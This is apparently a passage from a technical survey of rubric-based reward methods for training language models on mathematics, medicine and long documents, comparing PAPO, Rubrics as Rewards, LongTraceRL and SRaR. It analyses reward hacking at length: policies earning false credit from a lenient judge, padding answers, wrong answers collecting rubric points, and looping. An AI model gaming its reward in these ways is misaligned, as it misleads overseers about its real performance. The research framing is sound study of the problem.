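The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, a point at which the run by Tan and colleagues was still improving. With more training, the Rubric Reward Model might also have failed by step 700. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different batch sizes and Yuan and colleagues used half the learning rate, but the gap between 200 and 1,090 steps is large.

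| | Yuan and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Criteria | ten-point rubric for each problem | one three-level scale |
| Grader | 4B model trained on Gemini's grades | prompted 20B model |
| Reference solution | no | yes |
| Length limit in training | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Training steps | 200 | 1,090 |

The length limit is another strong candidate. A policy limited to 4,096 tokens has much less room for padding and could not have produced the collapsed run's 6,500-token responses.

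Rewarding wrong answers can't explain the difference by itself, because both graders could give points to a wrong solution. But it seems to have been necessary for the collapse. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the judge's score by the outcome reward, so that wrong answers always got 0, accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training.

They also ran two controls that kept the usual reward for right answers and added a bonus for length instead of a judge's score. When the bonus depended on length relative to the whole group, accuracy ended at 1.7 per cent. When it depended on length relative to the other correct solutions only, accuracy peaked at 47.0 per cent and ended at 40.5. A length bonus that wrong answers can also earn is enough to ruin a run, even without a judge.

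Problem-specific criteria may have helped Yuan and colleagues, since a rubric about divisibility gives no points for perpendicular vectors. Their grader's training may also have helped, because it had learned from graded solutions by a similar model. But training a grader doesn't always prevent collapse, as the runs with trained step models showed. Yuan and colleagues also concede that they can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of having Gemini as a teacher. The algorithm could also matter, because PPO doesn't divide by the spread within the group, which is the step that turns a lone 0.5 into +2.65.

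No experiment has isolated the effects of the criteria, the trained grader, the algorithm, the length limit or the number of steps. The most informative test would be to continue the Rubric Reward Model run to 1,000 steps with an 8,192-token limit. It would also help to know exactly what a judge gets wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge a known bias so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit it.

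### Turning a list of criteria into one reward

Many questions in medicine and science have no short answer that a program can check, so the rubric may have to supply the whole reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models turned a reference answer to each question into 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, was the judge.

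In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted share:

*reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria*

An Essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an Important one 0.7, an Optional one 0.3 and a Pitfall 0.9. A Pitfall criterion is met when the response avoids a given mistake, so avoiding the mistake adds to the reward. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

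Fixed weights can produce odd ties. A rubric with two Essential, two Important and two Optional criteria and one Pitfall has a total weight of 4.9. A response that fails only one Essential criterion gets 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or 0.80, and so does a response that fails one Important and one Optional criterion. If the Essential criterion was the correct diagnosis, these two responses shouldn't tie. With implicit aggregation, a judge gives one overall rating and can treat the wrong diagnosis as decisive. Implicit aggregation worked better overall, but explicit aggregation lets a team see which criteria produced a score.

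Compared with a judge that rates responses without a rubric, implicit aggregation improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 per cent. Both figures are relative. A smaller experiment, which trained on HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, shows where the improvement comes from:

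| What the judge used | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question and response only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer raises the score from 23.9 to 31.7, nearly two thirds of the full gain to 35.9. The weakest rubric method scores 32.0, which is hardly different from 31.7, although Gunjal and colleagues claim it is significantly better. Their results do support writing criteria for each question, since a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than question-specific rubrics.

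GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what this particular model accepts. The multiple-choice gain is much less open to this objection, but it's also smaller.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

Three of these researchers were also on a team that tested how much a policy exploits its judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The rubric score was again the whole reward.

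They separated two ways the score can mislead. To find the judge's errors, they gave the same responses and rubrics to a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Only the judge differed, so any difference in scores had to come from it. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the panel compare pairs of responses with and without it. If removing the rubric reverses the panel's preference, the rubric must be leaving out something important to the panel's judgment.

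Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started giving credit for. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
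| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in response length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Growth in response length, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was false credit. The exploitation rate can rise just because real improvements become rarer, but the medical policy also declined on an outside test, HealthBench. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

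The remaining exploitation under the stronger judge is harder to interpret. On a separate set of labels from medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit the panel rejected may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

Before training, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on more than 90 per cent of criteria, only slightly less than the 120-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model was also the judge in Tan and colleagues' training run that collapsed, though there it graded mathematics on a general scale.

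Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36 per cent of them, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, although the grading prompt required every part. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might prevent many errors of the first kind, though the study didn't test this.

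The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's scores kept rising until about the end, so they couldn't serve as a warning.

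A stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality still fell less after training with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weaker judge.

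The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. Such criteria made up 90.2 per cent of the total weight, and only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. A policy can therefore earn most of the points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be wrong or bloated.

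However, the comparison without a rubric was partly biased toward the untrained model's shorter answers, because the panel's instructions were to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. But the team also counted claims directly and found that incorrect claims increased as responses grew longer.

Newer methods try to fix the rubric or make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimizing the same list. Neither would obviously remedy the collapse that Tan and colleagues observed, because their scale had no list from which to drop criteria and already assigned 0 to solutions that ignore the question.

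## Combining the rubric score with answer correctness

In the run by Tan and colleagues that collapsed, the judge could give points to wrong answers. The natural fix is to restore the answer check and count the rubric score only for rollouts that pass it. *H²R* (2026), which proposes a training method for mathematical reasoning, found that 34.2 per cent of incorrect responses got high process scores without the check. When a problem states the claim to prove, a policy can copy that claim as its conclusion and write invalid steps before it.

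Several methods now give process credit only to correct answers. They combine the rubric and correctness scores in different ways, which matters because GRPO rescales every reward.

### Adding two advantages

Tan and colleagues' own method, published in March 2026, is Process-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO). It computes the advantage of each rollout in three steps:

1. The *outcome advantage* is the usual GRPO calculation. It takes the 1s and 0s from the answer checker and normalizes them over the whole group.
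2. The *process advantage* uses the judge's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, but only for correct rollouts. It subtracts the mean score of the correct rollouts and divides by their standard deviation. Wrong rollouts get 0, and so does everyone if fewer than two rollouts are correct.
3. The total is the sum of the two.

Scaling the two rewards separately before adding the advantages is called *decoupled normalization*. *GDPO* (2026) had proposed it two months earlier for combining rewards in general, such as one for correctness and one for format, and PAPO adds the restriction to correct rollouts. Adding the raw rewards first loses information, because a correct solution with a rubric score of 0 and a wrong one with a score of 1 both total 1 and get the same advantage. The reward with the larger scale can also dominate the update. In *Two is better than one* (2026), which trains on two rewards that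 need no answer key, one reward's effect on the update was about ten times the other's until the method normalized them separately.

Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge scores four of the correct ones 1 (clean) and the other two 0.5 (sloppy). The outcome advantages are +0.58 for correct rollouts and −1.73 for wrong ones, as in ordinary GRPO. The six rubric scores have a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.236, so the process advantage is +0.71 for a clean solution and −1.41 for a sloppy one. The total advantages are +1.28 for clean solutions, −0.84 for sloppy ones and −1.73 for wrong ones.

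PAPO therefore makes the sloppy solutions less likely even though they are correct. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that mixing correctness with other rewards can have this effect. Tan and colleagues intend the effect, and it appears in their logs, where the lowest advantage among correct rollouts is about −1.49. The penalty is milder when correct answers are rare. If only two rollouts are correct, with rubric scores of 1 and 0.5, their total advantages are +2.73 and +0.73, so training still makes the sloppy one more likely. This seems right, since a sloppy solution to a hard problem is better than none.

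### Multiplying the rewards instead

A simpler way to stop wrong answers from earning points is to multiply the rubric score by the outcome reward and run ordinary GRPO on the product. In the same group, the rewards are 1 for the four clean solutions, 0.5 for the two sloppy ones and 0 for the two wrong ones. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.415.

Tan and colleagues also tried *full normalization*. Like PAPO, it adds two advantages, but it normalizes the rubric scores over all eight rollouts, with incorrect rollouts scored as 0. The table compares the advantages from all four methods.

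| Rollout | GRPO | Multiplied | Full normalization | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rubric score 1 (four) | +0.58 | +0.90 | +1.48 | +1.28 |
| Correct, rubric score 0.5 (two) | +0.58 | −0.30 | +0.28 | −0.84 |
| Wrong (two) | −1.73 | −1.51 | −3.24 | −1.73 |

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and measured its accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
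|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.3 | 80.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Multiplied | 46.7 | 80.2 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| Full normalization | 49.6 | 81.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| PAPO | 51.3 | 82.3 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

Multiplying the rubric score by answer correctness prevented the collapse but was hardly better than ignoring the rubric. Tan and colleagues give two reasons. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference in correctness dominates the single normalization and suppresses the difference in quality. When every rollout in a group is correct, similar rubric scores still produce advantages near zero.

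The second reason can't be right under the paper's formulas. If all eight rollouts are correct, every outcome reward is 1, so the product equals the rubric score. PAPO's outcome advantage is 0 in such a group, and it normalizes rubric scores over the correct rollouts, which here are the whole group. Both methods therefore normalize the same eight numbers and get the same advantages. Similar scores don't lead to small advantages either, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. *ReCode* (2025), which gives process rewards only to code that works, makes the opposite claim, that its reward creates useful differences among solutions that are all correct.

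So unless the software does something that isn't in the formulas, PAPO's lead over multiplication must come from mixed groups, where it puts more weight on quality. In the worked example, a clean solution gets 2.12 more than a sloppy one under PAPO, compared with 1.21 more under multiplication. PAPO also protects correct solutions that the judge scores 0. Multiplication treats such a solution like a wrong one, and if it is the only correct rollout, the whole group provides no training signal. But this can't happen often, because the judge rarely gave a right answer a 0 in the comparison with human graders.

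The full-normalization run complicates even this account. It counts wrong rollouts as 0, so its rubric scores equal the products. Its total advantage is therefore the GRPO advantage plus the multiplied one, and the gap between clean and sloppy solutions is 1.21, the same as under multiplication. Yet it reached 49.6 per cent on OlympiadBench, nearly two thirds of the way from multiplication to PAPO. Something other than extra attention to quality must explain that part of the gain. It may be that full normalization counts correctness twice in mixed groups, which gives them more influence over the update than all-correct groups, or the gain may be due to chance.

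### Results across models

The main experiments trained each policy on 20,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Accuracies in the table are percentages averaged over four attempts per problem. The last two columns average six benchmarks: the four above, a science test (GPQA-Diamond) and a programming test (HumanEval).

| Policy | OlympiadBench before training | OlympiadBench, answers only | OlympiadBench, PAPO | Six benchmarks, answers only | Six benchmarks, PAPO |
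|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.4 | 35.3 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.5 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 47.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, with DAPO | 36.8 | 55.0 | 61.1 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

A fifth policy, SmolLM3-3B, is the only one outside the Qwen family. Across all five, PAPO won 28 of 30 comparisons. Both losses were on Qwen2.5-3B, where it scored 3.3 per cent against 4.2 on AIME 2025 and 36.3 against 38.8 on GPQA-Diamond.

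A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the individual gains are weak evidence on their own. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter policy's rise from 10.8 to 15.8 per cent amounts to about six more correct attempts out of 120. OlympiadBench is a better guide because it has many more problems.

The headline figures also come from each method's best checkpoint. GRPO reached 46.3 per cent at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0 by step 1,090, while PAPO's accuracy was still rising late in training. Comparing best checkpoints therefore understates PAPO's advantage at the end of the run. In a later set of matched runs, PAPO peaked at 50.0 per cent and finished at 49.7, while GRPO peaked at 45.0 and again finished at 43.0. PAPO led by 5.0 points at the peaks and 6.7 at the end.

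The two policies' solutions also read differently. One OlympiadBench problem is to count the pairs of positive integers that satisfy x² − 8x + y² + 4y = 5. Both policies rewrite this as (x − 4)² + (y + 2)² = 25. The GRPO policy finds the pair (1, 2) but rejects it because 1 "is not a positive integer in the context of the circle's radius", so it answers 3 instead of 4. The PAPO policy lists all twelve integer points on the circle, checks each one and gets the right answer.

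On problems that both policies solve, 47.7 per cent of the PAPO policy's solutions contain an explicit check of the answer, compared with 22.7 per cent of the GRPO policy's. For log₂(log₂(2x − 2)) = 2, both find x = 9, but only the PAPO policy substitutes it back. Tan and colleagues think the PAPO policy came to check more often because checks earn higher rubric scores. Some of these checks may raise the score without being useful, since a line beginning "Verify the solution" looks thorough even if it couldn't catch a mistake. The example with the circle is more convincing because the checking changed the answer.

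### Groups that teach nothing

Tan and colleagues attribute the widening gap to signal exhaustion, which they measured as the share of rollouts with zero advantage. Under GRPO, this share rose from about 40 to 69 per cent over the run. Under PAPO, it stayed near 44 per cent late in training, so about 56 per cent of rollouts still contributed to the update, roughly 1.8 times the 31 per cent under GRPO.

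Most of the groups that still give no training signal probably come from problems the policy can't solve. Late in the run, each policy got between 55 and 62 per cent of its training rollouts right. If 69 per cent of groups are unanimous and the mixed groups are about half right, then roughly 44 per cent of all groups are entirely correct and 25 per cent are entirely wrong. PAPO can't help with the entirely wrong groups, because it gives no process credit to a wrong answer. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search images, has the same limitation.

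PAPO's process advantage therefore acts mostly on problems that the policy already solves fairly often, because it needs at least two correct rollouts out of eight. If the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, it has only a 6 per cent chance of getting two. At 25 per cent the chance is 63 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 96 per cent. *VeriGate* instead uses process scores only when the answer check gives no signal, which includes groups where every answer is wrong. It reports far fewer wrong answers with high process scores than when those scores are the whole reward. But in groups where every answer is wrong, the policy can again learn from a well-written wrong answer.

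Two results give good reason to doubt that filling silent groups explains PAPO's gain. Under the published formulas, multiplication gives all-correct groups exactly the same signal as PAPO, but it barely improved on GRPO's accuracy. The other result comes from the Qwen3-4B experiment, which used DAPO. DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all get the same outcome, so signal exhaustion should have been much less of a problem. If the software discards these groups before adding the process advantage, PAPO can act only on mixed groups. PAPO still raised accuracy on OlympiadBench by 6.1 points, more than in any of the three Qwen2.5 runs.

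Signal exhaustion also can't explain by itself why GRPO got worse after step 750. Repetition may have contributed, since at 128 problems per step, 1,090 steps amount to about seven passes through the 20,000 problems, and step 750 falls near the end of the fifth. The choice of problems also matters. A reference model solved a fifth of the training problems in all eight of its attempts, so many groups were bound to contain only correct answers and provide no signal. Replacing problems once the policy always solves them would reduce the number of these groups without a judge.

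### How normalization magnifies the judge's mistakes

PAPO doesn't remove the danger, described earlier, that one mistaken 0.5 among eight correct solutions gets an advantage of −2.65. A single low score among *n* correct solutions gets a process advantage of −√(*n* − 1), however low it is. On the five-level rubric, a 0.75 for skipping some routine algebra would get the same advantage as the 0.5.

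This gets worse as the policy improves. In the comparison with human graders, about a quarter of the right answers deserved 0.5, so most of the judge's low scores were fair. Suppose that after training only 2 per cent of right answers deserve 0.5 and the rest deserve 1. If the judge's error rates don't change, about half of its 0.5s will be mistakes, and normalization will give them the same weight as the fair ones. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a related problem, where a fixed rubric becomes less able to distinguish responses as more of them satisfy it. Its solution is to update the rubric along with the policy.

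*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. If the true values in a group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation mostly magnifies noise. In an experiment with a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of responses, but it made little difference with a noise-free reward. Without the division, the misjudged solution in the example above would get −0.44 instead of −2.65.

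Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tested this on models that recommend products, where the reward was the share of people who had named an item. With per-group scaling, one person's vote out of 40 can count as much as all 40, and one run became unstable after about 850 steps. With batch scaling, performance kept improving. But per-group scaling worked well on another model once the method also controlled response length, so this magnification isn't always harmful.

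A third option is to give the process advantage less weight. PAPO weights the two parts equally. In the group with four clean and two sloppy solutions, a sloppy solution's total is negative only if the process weight exceeds about 0.41. A weight below that would still favour clean solutions without discouraging correct ones, and would proportionally reduce the effect of the judge's errors.

Another limit is that PAPO can penalize a correct solution more than a wrong one in the same group if the group has nine or more rollouts. For example, if 12 of 16 are correct and the judge scores one of those below the rest, that solution gets −2.74 while the wrong ones get −1.73. This can't happen with eight rollouts, though it comes close. If six are correct and the judge scores one of those below the rest, it gets −1.66 and the wrong ones get −1.73. A larger group gives better estimates of the averages,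 but it can also let a single error by the judge outweigh the answer check.

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), whose method is also called PAPO, prevents this. The method normalizes the two rewards separately, then combines them so that the secondary reward can't raise a response that the primary reward disfavours above one that the primary reward favours.

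A better judge makes these mistakes rarer. The run with the larger judge can't show how much this helps, because it also used the five-level rubric. The judge's scores do matter, since the method did worse than GRPO when random scores replaced them.

### Counting evidence in long documents

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to a different task, with a rubric that needs no judge. Its policies answer questions about collections of documents up to 128,000 tokens long. Each question requires a chain of eight steps through Wikipedia articles, for example from a people to a dynasty to a war to a river. A policy can guess the end of the chain without finding the earlier steps.

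The rubric is the list of people, places and things along the chain. A rollout's raw score is the share of these that it names, and training divides this by the highest raw score in the group. The reward is then

*reward = 0.7 × outcome reward + 0.3 × rubric score, if the answer is correct; otherwise 0*

If the best rollout in a group names six of the eight rubric items, a correct rollout that names six gets a reward of 1, and a correct one that names three gets 0.85. A wrong rollout gets 0 regardless of how many it names. In a group with four correct rollouts that name six items, two correct rollouts that name three, and two wrong rollouts, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.69, +0.33 and −1.71. Unlike PAPO, the method still encourages the weaker correct rollouts, because a correct answer always gets at least 0.7.

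That protection disappears when all eight rollouts are correct. If six get 1 and two get 0.85, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as for scores of 1 and 0.5. The 0.3 weight on the rubric therefore has no effect on the advantages in such a group.

The team trained three models for 200 steps on 2,815 questions. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks for long documents.

| Policy | Before training | Answers only | Answers and rubric |
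|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

The gain is large for the smallest model and modest for the others. On the 30-billion-parameter model, training on two existing datasets with answer-only rewards reached 63.3, almost the same as the 63.7 reached with the rubric. As with PAPO, these scores come from the best checkpoint, and the team ran three of the five benchmarks only once.

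Lin and colleagues then gave the rubric reward to wrong answers too, keeping the 0.3 weight. The smallest model's average fell from 59.0 to 57.1, still above the 53.7 from training on answers alone. Its scores dropped by about 5 points on two of the benchmarks and rose slightly on a third. During training, the combined reward ended up higher than in the original run even though accuracy and the rubric score were both lower, because wrong answers now received points for naming things, a mild form of reward hacking. The fixed weights probably limited the damage, since a wrong answer could receive at most 0.3 and a right one at least 0.7. Rollouts that merely listed more names received full-sized advantages only in groups with no right answers.

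Changing the rubric's weight had effects of similar size. The average was 58.3 with a weight of 0.1 and 57.1 with 0.5, so weighting the rubric too heavily lowered the average as much as applying it to wrong answers did.

Restricting the rubric to correct answers doesn't stop a policy from padding them. Responses grew longer with the rubric reward, and by about step 120 many hit the limit of 32,000 tokens before giving an answer. These got a reward of 0, so the policy moved back towards shorter responses, until the length began to climb again. Lin and colleagues see this as the method regulating itself. But this regulation depends on the length limit as much as on the answer check, because a policy that can name every item it has read and still finish in time isn't penalized for doing so.

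## Giving each reasoning step its own credit

PAPO and LongTraceRL give every token in a solution the same advantage, so a mistake halfway through gets as much credit as the sound steps around it. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happens and used the result to motivate SRaR, their method for crediting each step separately. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B before training it and had a language model judge every step. The published counts cover 997 of the solutions.

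| Final answer | Solutions | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 388 | 1,578 | 350 |
| Wrong | 609 | 1,622 | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. Wrong steps made up 18.2 per cent of all steps in these solutions, and an answer-only reward would encourage them. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9 per cent of the steps were right, and the same reward would discourage them.

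The 49.9 per cent figure is generous because the prompt told the judge to assume that all earlier steps were correct. A step that calculates correctly from an earlier mistake therefore counts as correct. Uesato and colleagues' annotators would have marked that step as incorrect, along with every other step after the first major mistake.

Uniform credit also does less harm when rollouts share a step. If six of eight rollouts reach the right answer and all eight open with the same line, GRPO gives that line an advantage of +0.58 six times and −1.73 twice, which adds up to zero. The harm comes mainly from steps that only a few rollouts contain.

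### From rubric items to step advantages

SRaR prompts the policy to put its reasoning under numbered headings (Step 1, Step 2 and so on) and its answer in a box. Following this format earns a tenth of the base reward, and a correct answer earns the rest. The judge then marks, for each item in the problem's rubric, whether the solution satisfies it and which step it concerns, with special codes for items that span the whole solution or match no step.

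Each satisfied item has a signed value, its share of the fixed budget for its type. The values of all the items at one step add up to its raw score, which SRaR compares with the other rollouts' scores for the same step number:

*rubric term of Step k = (its raw score − mean raw score for Step k) ÷ standard deviation of the scores for Step k*

The comparison includes only rollouts with at least one rubric item at that step number. The advantage of every token in the step is the outcome advantage plus the rubric term. Like PAPO, SRaR normalizes the two parts separately, but it also gives rubric credit to solutions with wrong answers.

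Take the earlier problem with x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Its three SUGGEST items (multiply, expand, conclude) earn 0.27 each, the PITFALL of losing the 2 costs 1.0, and the BONUS for the direct route earns 1.0. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions:

- Five multiply in Step 1, expand in Step 2 and conclude in Step 3.
- One restates the equations in Step 1, multiplies in Step 2, then expands and concludes in Step 3.
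- Two multiply in Step 1, lose the 2 in Step 2 and answer 12 in Step 3.

If the judge ties the BONUS to the step that reaches 10 and gives none to the wrong solutions, the advantages are:

| Solutions | Step | Raw score | Rubric term | Outcome advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five direct | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| | 3 | 1.27 | +0.49 | +0.58 | +1.07 |
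| One that restates | 1 | – | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| | 3 | 1.53 | +0.96 | +0.58 | +1.54 |
| Two that lose the 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| | 2 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −3.46 |
| | 3 | 0 | −1.71 | −1.73 | −3.44 |

Training now pushes hardest against the faulty expansion. But the sound first step of the two failed solutions still gets −1.73, because every solution that multiplied in Step 1 got the same score there, which makes the rubric term zero. SRaR helps more on hard problems. If only two of eight answers are right, each wrong solution has an outcome advantage of −0.58. If half the group gets a step right, the rubric term for those correct steps is +1, so their total is +0.42 even in a failed solution.

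### Is one solution's Step 2 comparable with another's?

In the example, SRaR compares one solution's multiplication with the other solutions' expansions, because both happen in Step 2. In Step 3, the solution that restates the equations gets about twice the rubric credit of the direct solutions because it has two SUGGEST items under one heading, even though its mathematics is no better.

*Back to the Definition* (2026) explains why comparing steps that have the same number in different rollouts is flawed. An advantage should measure how much better an action is than the alternatives in the same situation. All rollouts start from the same prompt, so their first steps are comparable, but their second steps follow different first steps, and averaging over them introduces a systematic bias. The paper criticizes an earlier step-by-step version of GRPO, but SRaR's comparison has the same form.

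Methods for training agents avoid this by comparing steps taken in matching situations. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares two steps only if they start from the identical state, such as the same page of an online shop. *TRCA* (2026), which assigns rubric credit, also accepts comparable states, such as pages of the same type. The drawback, according to *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a step with a unique context gets no signal. In mathematics, this would apply to almost every step after the first, since two solutions rarely match word for word up to that point. Matching steps by number is cruder, but it nearly always gives SRaR steps to compare.

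### Accuracy

The most useful baseline is Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which Gunjal and colleagues developed for medicine and science. Xie and colleagues gave RaR the same mathematics rubrics and judge as SRaR, but RaR merges the rubric items into one score per solution. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
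| GRPO, answers only | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| DAPO, answers only | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| RaR | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| SRaR | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Step credit adds 3.57 points for the smaller model and 2.75 for the larger one. Switching from GRPO to DAPO without a rubric adds 8.72 and 10.66 points, respectively. SRaR uses DAPO's training settings, so comparing it with plain GRPO would greatly exaggerate the rubric's contribution.

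Xie and colleagues argue that problems with more steps benefit more. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over RaR correlates strongly with the average number of steps in each benchmark (0.91), but this is based on only six data points, and the larger model doesn't show the same pattern. AIME 2025 has the longest solutions of the benchmarks whose step counts they give, averaging 3.6 steps. The small model gained 5.83 points on it, and the large one gained 0.83. On Minerva, which averages 1.6 steps, the small model gained nothing and the large one gained 6.62 points.

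Results within OlympiadBench are better evidence that SRaR helps on hard problems. Xie and colleagues divided its 674 problems into fifths by difficulty, which they judged by the length of the untrained model's responses. With the small model, SRaR's gain over RaR rose from 0.7 points in the easiest fifth to 13.4 points, or about 18 problems, in the hardest. SRaR's solutions in the hardest fifth were also much shorter, at 3,645 tokens compared with 5,933.

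### Looping

Much of that extra length may be *looping*, in which a model keeps revisiting the same work. Xie and colleagues count a response as looping if it has more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarts Step 1, or repeats another step heading, or if more than 10 per cent of its paragraphs are duplicates. They checked 960 responses per policy, 32 for each AIME 2025 problem.

| | Qwen3-8B before training | RaR | SRaR |
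|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that loop (%) | 56.8 | 48.1 | 26.5 |
| Self-correction phrases per response | 0.9 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy when looping (%) | 25.9 | 24.2 | 42.5 |
| Accuracy otherwise (%) | 16.1 | 53.4 | 52.8 |

The two trained policies are equally accurate when they don't loop. SRaR's lead in this sample comes from looping less often and from being right more often when it does loop. On one geometry problem, the RaR policy wrote 30,922 characters with 34 revision phrases and never gave an answer, while the SRaR policy solved it in 6,640 characters.

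Xie and colleagues attribute RaR's looping to reward hacking. They argue that the rubric rewards visible effort such as rechecking, so the policy does more of it. The table doesn't establish this. The policy looped even more often before training, when it almost never corrected itself, so it must mostly have repeated headings or paragraphs. Training with either rubric method replaced this repetition with self-correction, but without figures for a DAPO policy, we can't tell whether the rubric or reinforcement learning in general was responsible. The example rubric also gives no points for rechecking.

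Models can loop without any rubric. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops generally start when the reasoning reaches an impasse and continue because of the model's attention to its most recent text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces looping to errors in learning. In one case, a stronger model continued from the text just before a small model's loop and made substantial progress.

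The definition of looping also covers some useful rechecking, which would explain why 42.5 per cent of SRaR's looping responses are correct. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as looping only if it repeats text and reaches the length limit, and treats excessive reconsideration as a separate failure. A stricter count like this would show how much of the drop from 48.1 to 26.5 per cent comes from having fewer responses that never finish.

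### Faithful reasoning

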